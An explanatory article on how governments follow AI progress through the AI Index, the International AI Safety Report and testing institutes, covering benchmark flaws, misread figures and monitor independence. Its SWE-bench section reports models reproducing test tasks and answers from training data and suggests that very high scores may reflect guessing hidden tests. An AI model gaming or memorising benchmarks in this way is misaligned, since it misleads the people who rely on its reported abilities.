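# How governments keep track of AI progress: the AI Index, the International AI Safety Report and other monitors

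## What AI monitors do and how a measurement reaches a minister

Governments follow progress in artificial intelligence (AI) largely through a few monitors, which are organisations and publications that report regularly on the state of AI for outside readers. The best known are the AI Index, a yearly statistical report from Stanford University, and the International AI Safety Report, in which many experts assess research on the abilities and risks of AI. A United Nations scientific panel does similar work. Research organisations such as METR and Epoch AI publish regularly updated measurements of AI models, and a British state institute tests models itself.

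Ministers seldom see the test behind a figure in a briefing. By the time the figure reaches them, several people have usually passed it on, each shortening the account of it.

### Why governments rely on monitors

AI companies know much about their models that no government does, including what data they used for training and how the models did on internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that much of this stays private, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as protecting intellectual property. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than any the public can try. Outside scientists cannot build a comparable model to study instead, because a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020.

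Monitors close only part of the gap. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), takes many of its scores from company papers, blog posts and product releases, and assumes they are accurate. The UK's AI Security Institute closes more of the gap by testing some models before release, but it needs access from the developer to do so.

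It is less clear how well officials could judge the information if they had it. Bengio and colleagues write that some institutions struggle to build the technical capacity to engage with AI research, and that others may not yet appreciate the scale of the change. They do not identify which governments they mean.

AI also advances faster than governments usually act. A government normally sets its spending once a year, and a major law takes several years. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test built to be hard for AI, the best models gained 30 percentage points in a single year. Monitors have trouble keeping up too. A headline finding in the UK government's December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, was that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026 the AI Security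 Institute's internal estimate was 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* An official who put the December figure into a budget paper would have had an outdated number within about two months. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the resulting choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting until it may be too late.

### The basic terms

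General-purpose AI can perform a wide variety of tasks. An example is the model behind a chatbot that drafts letters and writes computer code. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and which models qualify changes quickly. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, made by the American company Anthropic, led the Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. Within weeks the UK institute was testing a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was well ahead of earlier models at cyber tasks.

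Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, and researchers usually count it in arithmetic operations. The largest training runs have probably used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of PhD-level science questions. Benchmarks become less useful through saturation and contamination. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer distinguishes good models from better ones. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, the fifteen best models in early 2026 all scored above 87%, with little more than four points between the first and the fifteenth. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data, which inflates the model's score. In 2025 critics alleged that Meta might have trained its Llama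 4 model on benchmark test data, which the company disputed. Outsiders can rarely settle such disputes because most developers do not currently track or disclose contamination.

### Four kinds of monitor

The AI Index is the oldest of the current monitors. It grew out of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) describes AI100 as a century-long periodic assessment of the field. AI100 began in December 2014 and published its first report in September 2016. Its organisers wanted more frequent figures and helped to start the index in 2017. Yoav Shoham, the computer scientist who conceived the index, complained that people discussing AI were "flying blind", as Stanford News reported in *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* (2017).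 Governments became involved later. In November 2023, world leaders at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned the shared evidence base that became the International AI Safety Report, which had its first edition in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. Britain set up its testing institute in the same month as the summit. The UN created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, and the panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva.

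In practice, monitors differ mainly in whether they measure anything themselves. An annual index gathers statistics from many suppliers, which for the 2026 AI Index include LinkedIn, GitHub, McKinsey and Epoch AI. A synthesis report reviews existing research and assesses which conclusions it supports. A tracker is a regularly updated measurement of one aspect of AI, such as compute or the length of task a model can complete. A state testing institute runs its own experiments on models, and much of its work may never become public. The UK's AI Security Institute tested more than 30 models in its first two years and until December 2025 shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies, as it explained in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

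| Kind | Examples | Who pays or hosts | Who writes | How often | Own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual index | AI Index | Stanford HAI, with gifts from companies and foundations | A small staff under a committee from universities and industry | Yearly since 2017, except 2020 | Little |
| Synthesis report | International AI Safety Report; UN panel's report | UK government and Mila, a Quebec research institute, supply the secretariat of the first; the UN hosts the second | Independent experts | About once a year; the UN panel adds short thematic briefs | Almost none |
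| Tracker | METR; Epoch AI | Independent research organisations | Their own researchers | As new models appear | Yes |
| State testing institute | UK AI Security Institute | National government | Government researchers | Public trends report since December 2025, and results on single models | Yes |

Some of the AI Index's funding comes from the industry it measures. Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Toutiao helped to pay for the first edition. Foundations have also contributed, including Open Philanthropy, which recorded a grant of $78,000 in 2021 under *Stanford University — AI Index*. An unofficial online guide, Business Data Solutions' *AI Index*, lists Google and OpenAI among the funders in 2026, and a co-founder of Anthropic sits on the steering committee. None of this shows that anyone altered a figure, and the 2026 edition openly criticizes the leading companies for disclosing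 so little. A state institute has a different sort of interest. The ministers who published the UK institute's trends report were also promoting the institute, which their press release called the world's flagship state-backed evaluation body.

Monitors also share data and people. Epoch AI supplies figures to the AI Index. The International AI Safety Report reprints charts from both, and its writers include Nestor Maslej, who also co-wrote the index, and a researcher from Epoch AI. An official who finds the same trend in three reports may therefore be looking at a single measurement.

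### From a test to one sentence

To test a new model on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of software engineering problems, a developer gives it the problems and calculates the percentage it solves. That percentage applies to the particular set-up tested. On another benchmark, which covers the use of outside software tools, xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 69.6% in a version that reasons before it answers and 58.3% in one that does not. Both results are correct, and either could appear in a headline about "Grok".

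A tracker such as Epoch AI then records the score beside those of other models. This makes a trend visible, but the test conditions and the identity of the tester tend to get little prominence. Who ran the test matters because outside testers have sometimes found that models did worse than their developers reported. A trend line through the best score at each date also describes only the leading models, while a government department may be using a cheaper or older one.

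Stanford HAI's AI Index then converts each year's best score on a benchmark into a percentage of the human baseline, so that many benchmarks fit on one chart. If people score 80 and the model scores 84, the chart shows 105%. On this scale, the best result on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% to nearly 100% in a year. The summary at the front of the index mentions the human baseline, but one sentence in the chapter on technical performance leaves it out. Anyone who copies that sentence alone will conclude that AI now solves nearly every problem in the test. The same chapter gives raw scores of about 76% and 77% for two models from the autumn of 2025, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

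Compilers can also misread what they compile. The chapter's highlights include an error rate of up to 42% in the questions of widely used benchmarks, with the worst figure for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the underlying chart is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the first fifty questions flagged by a detection method that are really faulty. The chapter puts the method's best precision at 84%, which is 42 out of 50. The chapter therefore seems to have reported a count of bad questions among fifty suspects as an error rate for the whole test. If so, the figure is almost no guide to how many GSM8K questions are wrong.

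A synthesis report restores some of the score's context. Bengio and colleagues print Epoch AI's chart of SWE-bench Verified and other tests, but an official who reads only the chart will miss their warning that models often do better in tests than in real use, a problem they call an evaluation gap. They cite a study in which an AI agent, a system that plans and acts with little human oversight, wrote working code that still needed considerable human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

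The summary at the front of a long report also tends to lose qualifiers. In their opening list of developments, Bengio and colleagues write that agents can "reliably" complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. The body of the report gives the success rate as 80% and adds that this is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professional settings. Errors can also appear when figures are copied. A chart of where "notable" AI models came from in 2024 went from Epoch AI, which decides what counts as notable, to the AI Index and then to the International AI Safety Report. The caption in the International AI Safety Report gives 64.5% to the United States, 24.2% to China and 12.3% to the rest of the world, which adds up to 101%.

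Synthesis also takes time. The 2026 edition, published in February, covers evidence from before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues describe such reviews, including their own, as static snapshots of a fast-moving field.

Many officials will meet even these reports second-hand. The United Nations University, or UNU, published a summary of the 2026 AI Index in which six companies stood within 25 points of each other on the Arena. The Arena's ratings resemble the Elo ratings of chess players. In the index, four companies stood that close, all of them American, and the two others, Alibaba and DeepSeek, were further back, so that the six together spanned 79 points. By the standard Elo formula, the expected share of votes for the stronger of two models is

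1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>),

where *d* is its lead in points. A lead of 25 points gives about 54% and a lead of 79 points about 61%. The difference is modest, but the mistake removed most of the distance between the American companies and the two Chinese ones, and that is the comparison a foreign ministry would care about.

On 15 April 2026, two British ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), wrote in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders, that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", down from eight previously. They attributed this to the AI Security Institute, whose fuller account, published in May, includes much that the ministers' short version omits. The doubling refers to the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 80% success. The tasks are self-contained hacking exercises that cover only some of the skills a real attack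 needs. Experts worked through a little over a third of them while being timed, and the other times are estimates. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. The doubling time of 4.7 months covers models from late 2024 until just before Mythos Preview, and dropping any single model from the calculation gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Some of the missing detail would have made the news more alarming. The institute limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text a model reads and writes, so it can compare models over time. Without that limit, the models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a doubling time.

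The ministers may have had a newer estimate than 4.7 months, since Mythos Preview had exceeded the earlier trend. The doubling time matters a lot for anyone planning ahead. Over a year, the length of task grows eightfold if it doubles every four months, just under sixfold if it doubles every 4.7 months, and a little less than threefold if it doubles every eight months. In their letter, Kendall and Jarvis asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level and to adopt the same basic protections that officials recommend against ordinary attacks, which is sound advice at any of these rates.

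The wording also varied. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that the institute had found Mythos "substantially" more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. About a week later Ofcom, the British communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services about the institute's evaluation of Mythos, describing the model as "incrementally" more capable at exploiting vulnerabilities.

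## The AI Index: a yearly statistical compendium

The AI Index covers a wider range of subjects than the other monitors. Its ninth edition came out in April 2026 and runs to 423 pages. The nine chapters deal with research and development, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and public opinion. Science and medicine have their own chapters for the first time.

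The AI Index takes most of its numbers from other organisations. This lets a small team cover a great deal, but each figure is only as reliable as its source, which few readers will look up.

### Who makes the index, and from what

Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of SRI International, a research institute, chair the eighteen-person steering committee. Sha Sajadieh edits the report and Loredana Fattorini manages the research, with help from two student researchers and three affiliated researchers. Each chapter also lists people who gave data, advice or comments, and the chapter on technical performance names fifteen. The team used ChatGPT and Claude to refine and copy-edit its drafts.

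Seven organisations supplied data: Epoch AI, GitHub, Lightcast, LinkedIn, McKinsey, Quid and Zeki. Each has its own definitions. Quid, a data-analysis company, produces the investment figures by searching company descriptions for phrases such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", then adding up the money invested in the firms it finds. A firm can therefore enter the statistics by describing itself as an AI company. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), Stanford's summary of the edition, puts global corporate investment for 2025 at $581.7 billion, up 130% in a year. Lynch warns that the figures for private investment probably understate Chinese spending, because much of it comes through state funds.

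Lightcast collects job advertisements from more than 51,000 websites and counts one as an AI job if it mentions any of over 300 skills. Remote sensing is on the list, so an advertisement for someone to interpret satellite images would count. Lightcast added 24 skills for 2026, so unless it also recounted earlier years with the longer list, part of any rise in AI jobs will come from the new definition. McKinsey's figures on business use come from an online survey of 1,993 people in the summer of 2025, 38% of whom worked for organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue.

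Zeki tracks where leading AI researchers and developers live. Using its data, the edition reports that the number moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. According to the appendix, people often delay updating their online profiles after a move, and Zeki assumes that anyone without a recent update still lives at their last known address. Someone who moved to California in late 2025 but didn't update their profile would not yet count as an arrival. The long decline may well be real, but the figure for the latest year is the least reliable.

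The appendix gives much more detail on some subjects than on others. For medicine, Stanford HAI prints the exact search terms the team used in PubMed, a database of medical research, so anyone can repeat the count. The method note on benchmarks, which produce the edition's most quoted figures, is a single paragraph that lists the kinds of source the team used and repeats the assumption that companies report their scores accurately.

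### What the edition found about AI's abilities

Most benchmark scores rose steeply in 2025. The table shows the top score from the edition's section on each of seven tests, and the human score where the edition gives one.

| Benchmark | What a model has to do | Best score | As of | Earlier best | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer PhD-level science questions | 93% | 2025 | 87.7% (late 2024) | 81.2% |
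| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions in dozens of subjects | 38.3% | 2025 | Under 10% (2024) | – |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve mathematics problems that can take experts days | 31.3% | End of 2025 | Near 0% (2024) | – |
| OSWorld | Carry out tasks on an ordinary computer | 66.3% | Early 2026 | About 12% | About 72% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Do a developer's jobs by typed command | 77.3% | February 2026 | 20% (February 2025) | – |
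| SWE-bench Verified | Repair faults in real software | 76.8% | February 2026 | – | – |
| ClockBench | Read the time from pictures of clocks | 50.6% | March 2026 | – | 90.1% |

The edition also includes results from tests of professional work. Models scored between about 60% and 90% in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and law, and on several of these tests the fifteen best models were within five points of each other. Robots succeeded at 89.4% of tasks in one software simulation but at only 12% of real household tasks.

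Stanford HAI calls this unevenness a "jagged frontier", and illustrates it with results in mathematics and clock reading. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. It scored 35 points, enough for gold, working in ordinary language and within the contestants' 4.5-hour limit. A year earlier Google's systems had scored 28 points, a silver, but they needed days of computing, and experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language. Yet on ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, the best model was right only about half the time. When models got the time wrong, they were typically out by one to three hours, compared with three minutes for people who made a mistake.

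The contrast is fair, but it joins two different systems, since Gemini Deep Think won the medal and the clock score belongs to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Comparing models on ClockBench alone makes the point better. Claude Opus 4.6, which led the Arena's chatbot ranking in the same month, read 8.9% of the clocks correctly. One explanation in the edition comes from researchers who trained models on 5,000 artificial pictures of clocks. The models improved on familiar designs but still failed on photographs and on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. Once a model confused the hour and minute hands, it also became worse at judging where each one pointed. An excellent result in one area is weak evidence that a model can do a simple task in another, so officials need a separate test for the simple task.

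The clock result is 50.1% in the list of main takeaways at the front and 50.6% in the chapter. That difference does not matter, but the edition has larger errors. In the text on Vibe Code Bench, which tests whether a model can build a whole web application, several models score below 15%, but the lowest score on the chart beside it is 31.5%. The text seems to describe an earlier version of the leaderboard. Lynch's summary gives a country's adoption rate as 54% instead of 64%.

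Some summaries are also broader than the data supports. The statement that AI agents still fail about one attempt in three is based on OSWorld, a particular set of computer tasks, in early 2026. On Terminal-Bench the failure rate was under a quarter, and Lynch cites a 93% success rate for agents on cybersecurity problems, up from 15% in 2024.

All of these scores are now old. By September 2026 Anthropic had released three newer versions of Claude Opus, numbered 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 97.0%, according to the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard run by Vals AI, an independent tester. The gain was largest on the longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 40% of the tasks that take a person between one and four hours, and Claude Opus 5 solved 90%. In mathematics, a newer system called Aletheia had overtaken the medal-winning system before the edition appeared, scoring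 91.9% to its 65.7% on a test of written proofs. The clock score may also be out of date.

### One headline, worked through

The rise on SWE-bench Verified from 60% to near 100% of the human baseline appears in the first of the edition's fifteen main takeaways. Busy readers will probably remember this figure, but understanding it takes some knowledge of the test.

SWE-bench dates from 2023. Its tasks come from twelve open-source programs written in Python. Users of these programs had reported faults or asked for changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A model receives one of these reports and the code as it stood before the developers dealt with it, and has to write its own repair. To pass, the repair must succeed on every hidden test. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should succeed once the fault is gone, and others check that the repair has not broken anything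 else. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the company made the "Verified" version in 2024. Experienced programmers reviewed 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500 that seemed clear and fair.

Most of the tasks are small. In one, the web framework Django accepts usernames that end in a line break, and the official fix changes the end of a search pattern in two places. According to Vals AI's breakdown, 455 of the 500 tasks would take a person less than an hour, and only three more than four hours. A high score therefore shows that a model can make short repairs to well-organised Python programs, but it is weak evidence that the model can design a new system or maintain an old government database.

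The headline figure of nearly 100% is relative to the human baseline, so it is much higher than the raw score. The best raw score in the edition's chart was 76.8%, which leaves nearly a quarter of the tasks unsolved. For that score to be nearly 100% of the human baseline, the human score must be around 80%. The AI Index does not state the human score in the chart, in the pages on SWE-bench or in the appendix's note on benchmarks. If it was 80%, the headline describes a rise in the raw score from 48% to a little under 80%. On the same scale, the raw score of 97% in September 2026 would be 121% of the human baseline.

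It is also unclear what a human baseline means here. Every task has a human solution that passes the tests, because the tests came with that solution. Programmers as a group therefore score 100%. A lower baseline must refer to something else, perhaps individual programmers working on unfamiliar code under a time limit, and the comparison depends heavily on how long that limit was.

The Decoder's news report *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) then left out the baseline, stating that performance on the test had jumped "from 60 to nearly 100 percent". If read as the share of tasks solved, this was untrue in April but close to true by September.

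A larger problem was that the benchmark had stopped working well. On 23 February 2026, about seven weeks before the index came out, OpenAI announced that it would no longer report scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to stop too. It had examined 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the hidden tests demanded a particular way of writing the repair, such as a function with a name that the task never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The remaining faulty problems had assorted defects.

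This percentage applies only to problems that OpenAI picked because a strong model kept failing them. The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole test. The true share may be somewhat higher, since nobody audited the other 362 problems in this exercise.

OpenAI's second complaint was contamination. The programs and their repairs are public, so they end up in the data that companies use to train models. OpenAI tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some tasks or their official solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen in training.

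OpenAI had a commercial reason to abandon the test, since an Anthropic model led the leaderboard in the index that month and OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 was four points behind. But OpenAI had also created the Verified version, and it published examples that outsiders can check. Later scores also support its case. If Claude Opus 5 solved 97% of the 500 problems, it failed only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Unless someone has since repaired those problems, a score that high is suspicious. The model may have become very good at guessing what the hidden tests required, or it may have seen the answers.

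Others criticised the test less severely but reached a similar view. Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which covers the organisation's own runs of the test and gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks contain errors. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the software through which models work on the tasks and raised the limits on how much text they could process. Scores improved significantly, although the models had not changed. Vals AI retired the test because the best models had saturated it.

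Passing the hidden tests is also a lower standard than satisfying a program's maintainers, the people who decide which changes it accepts. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers to review AI-written repairs that the automatic grader had marked as correct. The maintainers would have rejected many of the repairs. The sample was small, as they came from three of the twelve programs, which account for 95 of the 500 tasks. Still, the result supports the International AI Safety Report's warning that AI-written code can take effort to make usable in a real project.

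The edition's pages on SWE-bench mention neither OpenAI's announcement nor METR's study. The editors may have run out of time, since a 423-page report cannot change much in its last few weeks. AI's programming ability rose sharply in 2025, and results on Terminal-Bench, which uses different tasks, confirm it. But SWE-bench Verified, which the index put on its first page of findings, had become a poor measure of the increase.

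### Taking companies at their word

Stanford HAI trusts company-reported scores even though the technical chapter and the co-chairs' opening message both note that independent tests do not always confirm them. The edition does not explain why Stanford HAI still trusts them. The likely reason is that a team of seven cannot rerun hundreds of tests, and that for some models the developer's score is the only one available.

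Readers can make a rough check using the edition itself. A timeline at the start of the technical chapter gives SWE-bench Verified scores for several models, apparently from the developers' announcements. Vals AI later ran its own tests of the same models.

| Model | AI Index timeline | Vals AI's test | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.8% | 54.4% | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | 72.8% | 69.0% | 3.8 |
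| GPT-5.1 | 76.3% | 69.8% | 6.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | 70.0% | 7.2 |

All four models did worse in the independent test. This does not show that anyone reported a false number, because the test conditions differed. Vals AI gives every model the same very simple tools, while developers tend to use a set-up that suits their own model. Developers have also left out tasks that would not run properly on their computers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks. As a result, customers may never get the performance that a company reports.

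The difference matters most for comparing models. In the timeline, GPT-5.1 scores 3.5 points higher than GPT-5, a gain the editors cite as part of a significant advance. In Vals AI's test, it scored 0.8 points higher.

The AI Index avoids the problem in places. Its main chart of SWE-bench Verified uses only results from a common set-up, and puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 71.4%, nearly six points below the figure in the timeline. Many of the other charts, including those on tax, finance and law, come from Vals AI or other outside testers. So the assumption affects some figures much more than others. Readers can check the source line under each chart to see which, but the timeline gives no sources for its scores.

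### The 42% that was a count

Judging by the original paper, the technical chapter's "error rates" for benchmarks, which reach 42% for GSM8K, are almost certainly a misreading of figures labelled "Precision@50".

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, wanted to help experts find faulty questions without reading thousands of them. Their method uses the answers that many models have already given, 90 models in the case of GSM8K. If a question is sound, models that do well on the rest of the test should also tend to get it right. When strong models miss a question that weak ones pass, something is probably wrong with it, such as an incorrect answer in the key. The researchers calculated how closely success on each question went with success on the others, and gave experts the fifty most suspicious questions from each test. Their measure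 of success was

Precision@50 = (faulty questions among the 50) / 50.

A high value is good news about the method, because it means that the experts wasted little time on sound questions.

The editors of the index seem to have wrongly treated a score for the method as an error rate for the whole test, and to have printed counts as percentages. Truong and colleagues explain under the original chart that the number beside each bar is a count of faulty questions, and that each question is worth 2%. Precision@50 can therefore only be an even percentage. The index's values include 9%, 23% and 31%, which are impossible as percentages of fifty but make sense as counts. The next table treats the index's figures as counts. Its last column gives those faulty questions as a share of the whole test, which is a minimum because the experts looked at only fifty questions.

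| Benchmark | "Error rate" in the AI Index | Precision@50 | Questions in the test | Faulty share of the whole test, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 42% | 84% | 997 | 4.2% |
| MMLU, five subjects | 31% | 62% | 565 | 5.5% |
| ThaiExam | 26% | 52% | 560 | 4.6% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 23% | 46% | 998 | 2.3% |
| AIR-Bench (safety) | 9% | 18% | 5,693 | 0.2% |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 6% | 12% | 261 | 2.3% |
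| MMLU, clinical knowledge | 6% | 12% | 252 | 2.4% |
| OpenBookQA (general knowledge) | 2% | 4% | 500 | 0.4% |
| MMLU, school mathematics | 2% | 4% | 271 | 0.7% |

The share of GSM8K questions that are faulty depends on what counts as a fault. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 5%, but the expert labels they use mark 88 of 997 questions as faulty, or nearly 9%. Both figures cover unclear questions and wrong answer keys. When the researchers also checked the first hundred questions for grading errors, they found problems with about 30%. In nearly all of these, the automatic grader rejected a correct answer because of its format. On one question, it accepted "$7" but marked "$7.00" wrong. Another grading program might not do this, so the 30% reflects the grading method more than the quality of the questions.

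Even a few faulty questions can change the rankings once most models score near the top. When earlier researchers corrected GSM8K, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second place. The editors were right to raise the subject, but an official who reads that 42% of the questions in a standard test are invalid could reasonably decide to ignore benchmark scores altogether, which the paper does not support.

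Sanmi Koyejo, the paper's last-named author, is listed as a contributor to the edition's technical chapter, and Sang Truong, its first author, to the chapter on medicine. Either could have spotted the error at a glance, but it is possible that neither saw the page. Stanford HAI does not appear to have published a correction. A copy of the edition with an identifier from June 2026, two months after the launch, still contains the 42% figure.

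### How independent is it?

Stanford HAI calls the index an independent initiative and says it offers the most comprehensive "independently sourced picture" of AI's progress. Five of the eighteen committee members list a company as an employer: Anthropic, Google, Salesforce, AI21 Labs and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic and Google make models that were at or near the top of the edition's charts. The unofficial guide from Business Data Solutions lists Quid as a funder for 2026, alongside Google and OpenAI. If that is right, Quid both helps fund the index and supplies its investment data.

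Several facts weigh against making too much of this. The edition prints each member's employer beside their name. Jack Clark, the member from Anthropic, is not listed as a contributor to any chapter, and James Manyika of Google is listed under science and the economy but not technical performance. The seven members who joined for 2026 all come from universities or Brookings, a think tank. The editors also criticize the companies' secrecy, and Lynch adds that the average score on an index of company openness fell from 58 to 40 in a year.

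Companies influence the index more through what they publish than through who sits on the committee. They choose which tests to run, under what conditions, and which results to release, and the editors accept the numbers. Calling that part of the report "independently sourced" overstates its independence.

Stanford HAI also publishes the data behind its charts for anyone to download, so outsiders can catch some errors by redrawing a chart or checking a sum. This would have been little help with the 42%, because a spreadsheet with the same number under the same heading would look consistent. Finding that error required reading the caption in the original paper.

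## The International AI Safety Report: an expert assessment for governments

While the AI Index mainly collects figures, the International AI Safety Report assesses what existing research supports. Twenty-nine governments, including China's and Britain's, each nominated an expert to comment on the current edition. Officials in countries that agree on little else can therefore work from the same account of the evidence.

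The second edition came out on 3 February 2026. Its conclusions were mostly careful, but several are now out of date.

### From Bletchley to the second edition

Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) names the UN's climate panel as the model for the report that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, became the report's chair.

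An interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, appeared in May 2024, shortly before the next summit, in Seoul. *Bengio's landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks*, a Canadian news article in The Logic, called it "the world's highest-stakes literature review". According to the article, the report's main conclusion was that AI was moving very fast in an unclear direction. The first full edition, with contributions from 96 experts, followed on 29 January 2025, ahead of a summit in Paris.

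That edition was soon out of date. In October 2025 the chair, Bengio, and the two lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year could not keep up, so they had decided to publish shorter Key Updates between editions.

The first of these, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covers AI abilities and their consequences. It attributes many of the year's biggest gains to "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers trained these models by rewarding correct solutions and let them use more compute on each question. The first Key Update puts the best score on Humanity's Last Exam at about 26% in August 2025. That figure was soon out of date, as the AI Index gives 38.3% for the end of that year.

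The second Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), appeared in November under the same main title and covers safeguards. An Australian government web page, *Second key update* (2025), still listed two updates when officials revised it in June 2026.

### How a sentence gets in

A team of 34 people, including Bengio, wrote the 2026 edition. Most of them work at universities, research institutes or think tanks. Outside specialists read early drafts of the sections. The team then sent a full draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, 24 senior advisers, and reviewers from about thirty civil society organisations and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

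None of these reviewers can insist on a change. The writers consider each comment and use it where they think it appropriate, and Bengio has final responsibility. Bengio and colleagues state that the panel gave only technical feedback and that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. The writers therefore don't have to negotiate every line, and a country's name on the list is not evidence that its government agrees with the contents.

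The press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) loosely describes the report as "authored" by over 100 independent experts. That figure includes the many people who advised on the text without writing it.

The review is also less external than it looks. SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience are civil society reviewers, and each also employs one of the writers. The British government commissioned the report and holds the copyright, and part of the secretariat sits in its AI Security Institute, whose experiments the report cites as evidence. Bengio also has an interest, because the section on loss of control describes research into AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own, the approach he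 is developing at LawZero, a non-profit. Experts in a small field will always have connections like these, but officials should know about them.

The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. Most sections end by describing a difficult trade-off for policymakers. For loss of control, for example, the trade-off is that keeping AI out of critical systems may sacrifice benefits, while allowing it in may increase the danger if safeguards fail.

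The report puts an asterisk beside a reference if a for-profit AI company published the work or if more than half of its authors belong to one, so readers can see where a claim depends on the companies themselves. In the second Key Update, the statement that three leading developers had strengthened protections against biological misuse has three references, all with asterisks, so officials can see that the companies are the only source.

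The system has gaps. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, and PaLM-E, a model for robots, are both mainly the work of researchers at Google or its sister company Isomorphic Labs, but neither reference has an asterisk. Under the rule, a paper with exactly half its authors at companies would not get an asterisk, and neither would an academic study that a company paid for. The executive summary has no references, so anyone who reads only that part will not see the asterisks.

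### The missing signature

The United States is not among the nominating countries. The nominators are 29 nations, the UN, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the EU, according to a notice on Bengio's website, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The 2025 edition had 30 nations, and its contributors included the US Department of Commerce. Both Key Updates also give the number as 30, so the change came after they were published.

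Bengio confirmed at the launch that the American government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put its name to the final version. The Department of Commerce did not answer a journalist's question about the decision. The government may have disliked something in the text, or it may have been avoiding international commitments in general, since it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. The second explanation seems more likely, because a seat on a panel that gives only technical advice would have committed the government to very little.

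The practical loss is limited because researchers from Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and MIT helped write the report, and the largest American AI companies reviewed it. But most of the leading models come from the United States, and its government has more power over their makers than all 29 other governments.

### What the 2026 edition concludes

Bengio and colleagues found that AI models' abilities had improved rapidly but unevenly. Models did better at mathematics, science and programming, yet still struggled to count objects in a picture or to recover from small mistakes in a long task. A pop-up advertisement on a website could make an AI agent fail its task. Performance also varied by culture. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. This gap matters to any government outside the West that plans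 to use the models.

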